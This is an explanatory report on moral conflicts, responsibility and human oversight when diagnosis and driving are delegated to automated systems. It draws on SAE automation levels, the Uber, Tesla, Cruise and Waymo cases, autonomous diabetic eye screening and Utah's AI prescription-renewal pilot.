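# Delegating medical diagnosis and driving to machines: moral conflicts, responsibility and oversight

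## What is handed to the machine, and what answering for an outcome means

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting its output take effect unless a person intervenes. Software can now report some breast scans as normal without a radiologist reading them, and some cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A mistake in either setting can injure or kill, and nobody can sensibly blame or punish a machine for it. This report covers the moral conflicts that delegation creates, who answers for bad outcomes, and what oversight people still have to provide.

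Two invented cases show where the difficulties start. In the first, a woman of 56 has a routine mammogram. Software classes the images as clearly normal, no doctor looks at them, and a letter invites her back in two years. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and a radiologist who rechecks the old images can see the tumour. In the second, a driverless car is taking a passenger across a city at dusk when a man steps out from behind a parked van. The car brakes too late and hits him, breaking his leg.

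Suppose instead that the software had only marked a suspicious area and a radiologist had then called the scan normal. The software would have been an assistive system, which advises or helps a person who still decides. The software in the first scene is an autonomous system, because its decision takes effect without a person approving that particular decision. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats the difference as a spectrum. At the low end, people hand over some of the deciding, but the human in charge remains responsible for carrying out the recommendation. At the high end, they hand over both the decision and the action.

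### The driving levels

The usual six-level scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. The levels differ in which of these tasks the human does and which the system does while it is on.

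| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, takes over at once when necessary |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Need not watch, but must respond to a request to take over |
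| 4, high | Does all the driving within set conditions, and handles its own failures | Rides as a passenger |
| 5, full | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Rides as a passenger |

For responsibility, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most. A Level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the person in the seat is still the driver, because they have to watch for hazards and decide how to respond. At Level 3 the system takes over that job. The person may look away, but has to be ready to take over when asked and to notice evident faults such as a broken suspension. At Level 4 the person no longer has to be ready. If the passenger sleeps through a prompt at the motorway exit, the car has to reach a safe state on its own. The passenger also has less control, because a Level 4 system may delay disengaging when the user asks, whereas a Level 3 system disengages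 immediately.

If a woman was in the driver's seat of the hypothetical car, her responsibility for the accident depends on the car's level of automation. At Level 2, she should have been watching the road. At Level 3, the design allowed her to read her email, and she did nothing wrong in her role if she received no request to take over. At Level 4, she was a passenger, even though she was in the driver's seat.

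These levels don't measure how capable a car is. Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades, as SAE International points out, because a fixed course behind barriers is easy to drive. Mercedes's new system can drive a car through city streets from start to destination, but it is still Level 2. The driver has to pay attention and keep both hands on the wheel, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

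The manufacturer sets a driving system's automation level. Nobody can work out the level by observing the car, because it depends on the role the design expects the person to play. A driver who stops watching is still the driver, though a negligent one. SAE International says these roles are technical, not legal. Even so, a company that labels its system Level 2 has decided that the driver is supposed to be watching, before any court or victim has a say.

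Car makers have lately been moving back from Level 3 to Level 2. Mercedes was the first to sell a Level 3 system in the United States, in late 2023, but has temporarily dropped it, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW planned to do the same in the spring of 2026 with its own system, which worked only on motorways and only up to 60 km/h. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) attributes the decision to the system's high cost and the few situations in which it could be used. Both companies are now working on more capable Level 2 systems, so in private cars the machine is taking on more of the driving while the person keeps the duty to watch.

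Level 2 fits awkwardly into the division between assistive and autonomous systems. The car steers without anyone approving each movement, because there is no time to do so. SAE International still classifies Level 2 as driver support because the driver must watch the road and judge what to do. In practice, the system is assistive only while the driver keeps watching.

### The medical counterpart

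Medicine has no scale that everyone uses, but its software falls roughly into advice, triage, and decision without review.

Advice is the oldest form of delegation. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, distinguishes two generations of advisory tools. Those from the early 2000s only mark regions for the radiologist to inspect, while later ones also estimate how suspicious each finding is. The radiologist reads the scan in both cases.

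Triage software changes the order or speed of care. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* describes an American product that lets radiologists sort their worklist so that the scans most likely to need attention come first. At a San Francisco hospital, doctors use a risk score computed from the mammogram to send high-risk patients for further imaging, and a biopsy if necessary, on the same day. MedImaging notes that the score does not replace the radiologist's reading. A doctor eventually looks at the scans the software ranks low, but those patients may wait longer, and the delay can harm them.

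With the third kind, no doctor looks at the scan. In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself, the first such certification in breast imaging. The company calls this "autonomous triage", a confusing name because the software takes scans out of the radiologist's queue altogether. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certification covers only organised screening and excludes patients with symptoms, every scan not classed as clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist, and national guidelines decide whether a programme may use the software at all. The software is attractive because European programmes read every mammogram twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% are normal.

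People still oversee this arrangement, but they watch each site's overall performance rather than individual cases. A monitoring system tracks the site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests), and returns the site to full human reading if the figures fall outside set limits. This may catch software that has begun to miss more cancers than it should, but it offers little to a woman whose tumour the software missed while the site's figures were within those limits.

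Medicine's nearest equivalent to the SAE levels is *CPT Appendix S*, an appendix to the American Medical Association's procedure codes, which American doctors use to report their services. An expert panel revised it in May 2026. Software is "assistive" under the appendix if it supplies relevant data without a score or conclusion, "augmentative" if it produces a meaningful score or category, and "autonomous" if it interprets and concludes independently. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor must accept or reject. At Level II the recommended action goes ahead after a doctor has had a reasonable chance to stop it. At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor steps in.

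These labels classify software by its output, whereas the SAE levels classify systems by the person's role, so the two scales do not correspond. A Level I "autonomous" product leaves the decision to the doctor, so it is assistive in the ordinary sense. Delegation begins at Level II, where the software's decision takes effect unless the doctor objects. The software in the invented scan scene is closest to Level III, though unusually the action it initiates is a two-year period in which nothing more happens to the patient.

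The boundaries matter in practice. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes for AI services, up from one in 2021, and that doctors had asked for clearer guidance on when they must interpret an output and when it can stand alone. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the original taxonomy, said in an earlier AMA article that autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". That description fits Level I well but is harder to reconcile with a scan that no physician opens.

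### Five senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and disputes about machines often confuse them. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, start from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means only that someone or something helped cause the outcome. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as checking brakes or reading scans. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, which can exist without moral fault.

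Answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to the people it affected, should be treated separately from these four. Ryan and colleagues describe something close to it when they distinguish holding someone to account from asking whether that person's contribution was voluntary.

The scan scene, with a few facts added, shows how widely these can differ. The clinic had replaced its X-ray machine in the spring, and on the new images the software began to clear scans it would earlier have sent to a radiologist. (Vara itself says new hardware can cause performance to drift.) The developer's monitoring team noticed and asked the clinic to have radiologists read every scan again. A manager at the clinic, facing a backlog, put this off for three months, during which the woman had her scan.

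The software and the new machine both caused the tumour to be missed. The monitoring team's job was to detect the change, and it did. The manager is most to blame. The programme's lead radiologist owes the woman an explanation, although he never saw her images and had no part in the delay. The hospital, as the manager's employer, may well have to pay compensation.

If there had been no delay, and the drift had stayed within limits that everyone had good reason to accept, the outcome would still have causes. The radiologist would still owe an explanation, and someone might still have to pay. But it would be hard to name a person who deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

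The senses of responsibility constrain one another a little. According to Ryan and colleagues, writers generally treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Liability does not always require even causal responsibility, since the law can make an employer pay for harm the employer did nothing to cause.

### The parties

The candidates are much the same in medicine and driving:

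- the user, meaning a driver, a passenger, or a patient who deals with the software directly
- the professional who makes the decision or supervises the machine, such as a radiologist, a safety driver or a remote worker
- the hospital or fleet operator, which chooses the system, decides where to use it and employs the people around it
- the developer, a term that here takes in the car maker, the software company and their suppliers
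- the regulator, which lets the system into use and can withdraw it

Each entry stands for many contributors. Ryan and colleagues point out that the training data may come from several organisations, the software libraries from open-source projects, and the computing from a cloud provider. In 1980 Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Ryan and colleagues worry that people then blame the nearest human operator, who did not create the faulty output and may not have understood the system well enough to foresee it.

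Machine learning can also make errors harder to trace. Burton and colleagues give the example of software that puts the chance of a pedestrian in one part of a video frame at 83%. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human eye, it puts the chance of a pedestrian at 26% and of a road sign at 67%. If a similar error delayed the brakes in the second invented scene, engineers might establish that it happened but still be unable to attribute it to a line of code or a person.

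### What the evidence can show

Court cases and accident investigations give the fullest account of who was blamed and who paid after a particular event. But they are few and unusual, and a settlement can end a case before anyone rules on fault.

The best evidence on whether delegation makes people safer is results from systems in daily use, provided the study tested the system now on offer. Vara's certification shows how easily the system studied can differ from the one on offer. The main study behind it covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support against 5.7 without. But radiologists still read those scans and chose when to use the software. As The Next Web observes, the study did not test the software on scans that nobody reads.

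Surveys record what people say they want or would accept. The Radiological Society of North America reported that 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll around its 2025 meeting thought AI was not ready to interpret chest X-rays entirely alone. This figure reflects the views of the people who chose to answer, and is weak evidence of how accurate the software is.

Controlled experiments are better at identifying causes. A researcher can change one detail of a story, such as whether the doctor overrode the software, and measure how participants assign blame, or can plant errors in a machine's output and count how many a supervisor catches. However, participants usually know that no patient or pedestrian is at risk. Experiments on blame can also show only whom people blame. Whether that person deserves it is a philosophical question, and philosophical argument cannot establish how often the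 hard cases occur. Laws determine who must pay and who must supervise the machine, but they do not show whether supervisors notice its mistakes.

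## Driving cases: who was held to answer after crashes and violations

After a crash involving an automated car, investigators look for the cause, prosecutors decide whether anyone committed a crime, civil juries decide who should pay, and regulators decide whether the cars may stay on the road. In four American cases, a safety driver, a car maker and two robotaxi companies faced the consequences.

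### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, which did all the driving on a fixed, mapped route while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but during testing Vasquez had to supervise the system much as the driver of a Level 2 car does.

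The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
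|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
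| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not work out where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road. When it classed her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it assumed she would continue along her lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classed that person as a pedestrian, and it never classed Herzberg as one.

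At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to then hold off braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began.

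After the pause, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, even if hard braking would have made the collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, but Uber's self-driving system switched it off whenever that system was in control. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes could not prioritise one command over another when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a reputation to protect, but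 in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the car also either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers had solved both problems and left Volvo's braking on.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

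Accounts differ on what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading Uber staff messages on a work phone on her knee while the programme played on a personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The camera facing her did not show where the phone was. She was not watching the road on either account, but reading a work message would implicate Uber more than watching television would.

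Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its safety drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. In the ten months or so to February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. The division testing the cars had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

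The NTSB also pointed to extensive research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, so her failure to watch was a hazard Uber should have planned for, as well as a breach of her duty.

The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

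The criminal consequences were much more one-sided. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they handed the Tempe case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County. Polk referred to a thorough review of the evidence but gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB did not adopt its findings about Uber's safety culture until eight months after her letter.

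Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reported that her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame because removing the second employee from the car had made a crash inevitable. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

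Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The brake and the steering wheel worked, and she had time to use them. But she had no control over the braking pause, the disabled Volvo system or the lack of a second operator beside her. Many people at Uber made the decisions behind all three over months, so it is harder to hold any one of them criminally responsible than a driver whom a camera recorded looking away.

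Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of her death. The family's lawyer did not disclose the terms. The settlement spared Uber a lawsuit in which a court might have set a precedent on liability for automated cars (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*).

### Benavides v. Tesla

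On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

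McGee did not have to reach for his phone. He was also pressing the accelerator, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. The Chamber argues that pressing the pedal overrode the car's safety features, so the car was responding to its driver's input.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that it could and should have built the car to refuse to run Autopilot on that kind of road, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, and brake by itself for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" leads drivers to expect too much. In its ruling that sent the case to trial, the court mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to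 Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla owed about $243 million: $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

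McGee and Tesla could both be at fault because a crash can have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. McGee was looking for his phone when he hit the SUV, and he would have stopped if he had been watching the road. The jury could also accept that he would have stopped, or would not have been relying on Autopilot there, if Tesla had designed the system differently.

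Florida law also judges drivers by whether they drove carelessly, and manufacturers by whether a defective design or an inadequate warning contributed to the injury. Courts can ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Car makers know that drivers often get distracted. McGee's carelessness could therefore count against Tesla as well as against him, because a safer design would have guarded against it. A manufacturer still has a duty to plan for drivers who fail to watch the road, even if it calls its system Level 2.

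Benavides and Angulo were on the roadside and bore none of the fault, so McGee's 67% share did not bar their claim. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most American states, a driver who bears 67% of the fault can recover nothing from the manufacturer, so a driver's family might receive nothing even if a jury took the same view of Tesla's design.

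Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In its brief, the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that under Florida law a product is judged by the technology of its time. It adds that the missing features carried their own risks, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind.

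The concern about false braking is serious, and Uber gave a similar reason for its one-second pause. But it applies only to the braking feature and doesn't explain why Tesla could not have watched the driver with a camera or restricted Autopilot to certain roads. The Chamber answers that few cars had those features and buyers did not expect them. That helps Tesla more under a test of what consumers expect than under a test of whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

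The appeal may be more likely to reduce the punitive damages than to overturn the finding of fault. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the award to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

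In another fatal crash, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family sued Tesla and the driver, who said that Autopilot had been on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). This finding makes it harder to blame the system's driving, but after the Key Largo verdict, it does not necessarily clear Tesla.

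### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

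Nobody was in the taxi to stop it from moving off again. Engineers Cruise hired to review the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and checked before driving on. The driver who fled bears most of the blame for the first collision, but the dragging came from a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed for use after a crash.

The next morning, Cruise staff described the crash to federal safety officials without mentioning the dragging, which people at the company already knew about. Cruise also left it out of the written report it filed that day. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to play the full video in their meetings with officials rather than describe what it showed, but poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone, but it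 criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude towards regulators.

Even on this charitable reading, Cruise failed in its duty to explain. An official who watches a broken-up video without knowing what to look for may miss the most important part, which Cruise's staff knew about and could have described in one sentence.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a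 $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. It also settled privately with the woman.

All three public penalties were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for dragging the woman. A complete account on the first morning would have removed the grounds for those penalties and let regulators decide sooner whether other Cruise cars might also drag someone. Answerability depends on whether the people who hold the software's records are willing to tell regulators and victims what those records show.

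### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus picks up or drops off children with red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Waymo's driverless Level 4 taxis have repeatedly had trouble with this rule. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta the month before. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists no injuries and estimates that about 2,000 vehicles used the system. On 10 December Waymo told the regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

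Most of the known incidents happened in Austin, Texas. School Bus Fleet reported that the city's school district had counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars, and the violations continued after the recall.

An incident on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo announced the recall, shows that errors could also come from sources other than the car's software. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. Just before eight in the morning, a bus stopped to pick up children on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

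The Waymo car sent a message to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and no crash occurred.

In Tempe, Uber had relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In Austin, the car correctly stopped and drove on only after a worker gave it a wrong answer, so human oversight introduced the error, or at least confirmed the software's own. If the car had waited until the stop arms folded away, the worker's answer would not have mattered.

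It is too early to decide how much blame the worker deserves. The NTSB has not yet said what images the worker saw, how clear they were, or how many other requests were waiting. The question was also badly worded because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the worker missed the bus, missed the lights, or misread the question. Waymo chose the wording and decided how much weight the car should give to the answer, so even if the worker was careless, that would not fully explain the error.

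The worker was providing what SAE International calls remote assistance, which means giving information or advice from elsewhere to a driverless car that continues to drive itself. The worker was therefore not driving the car in the ordinary sense. Texas law forbids a driver to pass a stopped school bus, but a traffic offence that assumes a person at the wheel is awkward to apply to an empty car. The investigations have concentrated on Waymo. A Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote workers, according to School Bus Fleet.

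Waymo cars kept passing buses. The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Another Waymo car passed a bus on 25 March while children were getting on and off, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the agency may not determine a probable cause before 2027 or 2028.

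These incidents put children at risk, but investigators have not reported that any were hurt. With no victim to compensate, a civil jury may never hear about the incidents, so regulators are the main people who can hold the company responsible for a dangerous pattern before somebody gets hurt.

### How the cases came to light

Only some cases like these reach the public. Investigators look into deaths and events that happen for the first time, and Herzberg's death was both, as the first of a pedestrian involving an automated test car. An injury that would have drawn little attention in an ordinary crash may lead to years of inquiry if the car was driving itself. A near miss that nobody films may leave no public record.

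Settlements also make verdicts a poor guide to how often a manufacturer is at fault, because a company has good reason to settle the claims it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win. Many suits over Tesla's driving features had ended in settlement or dismissal before the Key Largo verdict, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) shows that the company has continued to settle since. With so few verdicts, one jury's split of 67% to 33% is weak evidence of how another would divide the blame.

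Districts also differ in how well they can detect violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras could have just as many violations and report far fewer, so Austin may stand out partly because of its cameras.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate. The 19 violations in Austin would be a much higher rate if Waymo cars had met 100 stopped buses than if they had met 10,000. The violations also do not show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus on 12 January. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The other drivers may have been careless, or Uber's cars may have braked in ways those drivers did not expect.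 Deciding between these explanations would require the circumstances of each crash. Judging whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers requires crash rates per mile for both on similar roads.

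## Medical cases: autonomous eye screening, AI prescription renewal and malpractice claims

The companies in the driving cases faced consequences only after a crash or a violation. In medicine, the maker of one autonomous system offered in advance to accept liability for the system's errors, and Utah addressed some questions of responsibility in writing before it let a chatbot handle prescription renewals. Courts have had little chance to rule on either arrangement.

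### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness but often has no symptoms until it is advanced, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. The IDx-DR system lets a primary care clinic do the check without an eye specialist. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes it, which is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore.

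A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a retinal camera. The software checks that the photographs are clear enough, then looks for signs of disease. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, it recommends referral to a specialist; otherwise, it recommends repeating the screening in 12 months. No specialist looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the system in April 2018. It was the first device the agency had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. In the trial that supported the authorisation, staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes. Specialist graders judged a fuller set of images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people whose results the researchers could compare,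 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected it in 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%).

The software therefore gave 581 negative results, of which 25, or about one in 23, were wrong. Those 25 people had a disease that needed a specialist, and the standard advice would have been to come back in a year. Because the trial compared the software with expert graders, it does not show how many of the 25 would have had their disease found by other means. Many people with diabetes get no eye examination at all.

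A family doctor usually can't check the software's result. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Tobey and Char argue that the maker of an autonomous system should accept liability for harm caused by its output, provided the clinic uses it properly and for its authorised purpose. They think it unfair to hold clinicians liable for a decision those clinicians were not comfortable making themselves. The company adopted this rule for its own product and took out malpractice insurance.

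The promise covers a narrow kind of error. If a clinic screens a suitable patient, takes clear photographs and gets a negative result although she has the disease, the maker has agreed to take responsibility. The clinic still has to choose suitable patients, pass on results and arrange referrals. The FDA advised against using the system on people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, or with a history of laser treatment in the eye. If a technician screens a patient who has mentioned floaters, the clinic is responsible for that mistake. Because the software screens only for diabetic retinopathy, a negative result does not rule out glaucoma.

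Even a wrong result in a suitable patient may not make anyone liable. The FDA authorised a system that missed about one case in eight in its trial, so a patient whose disease it misses may have received the product described on the label, with no software defect and no carelessness by anyone. A company that accepts liability agrees to bear what the law imposes, which in her case might be nothing. A promise to compensate every patient harmed by a missed case would go further.

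The promise also does not stop the patient from suing the clinic. A clinic that wants reliable protection needs a contract in which the maker agrees to cover the clinic's costs.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular state rules for a company while the state studies its product. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot handles prescription renewals. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025 for a 12-month term, despite the word "draft" in the title, and the service opened in January 2026.

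The agreement suspends enforcement of three sets of rules but does not limit patients' right to sue. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise a renewal, which would otherwise amount to practising medicine without a licence. It also relaxes some duties of telehealth providers, and will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software approved, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

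A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. It then asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit the guidelines, it can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It can renew about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives but no controlled substances. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

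The software has to pass the case to a doctor if the records show a newer dose, the answers conflict, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

Renewing a prescription is a treatment decision that presupposes a diagnosis, although Doctronic's proposal describes this work as "repetitive administrative tasks". Somebody has to judge whether the patient still has the condition, whether the drug is still right for it and whether its benefits still outweigh its risks. The drug list gives propranolol for high blood pressure and also for migraine, anxiety and tremor, so the software needs the reason for the prescription to assess whether the drug is working. If the original doctor made the wrong diagnosis, each renewal prolongs the mistake. Utah officials described the agreement as the first to let AI legally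 take part in medical decision-making for renewals, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The software is assistive in the first phase, because a doctor approves each renewal, and becomes autonomous in the second. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

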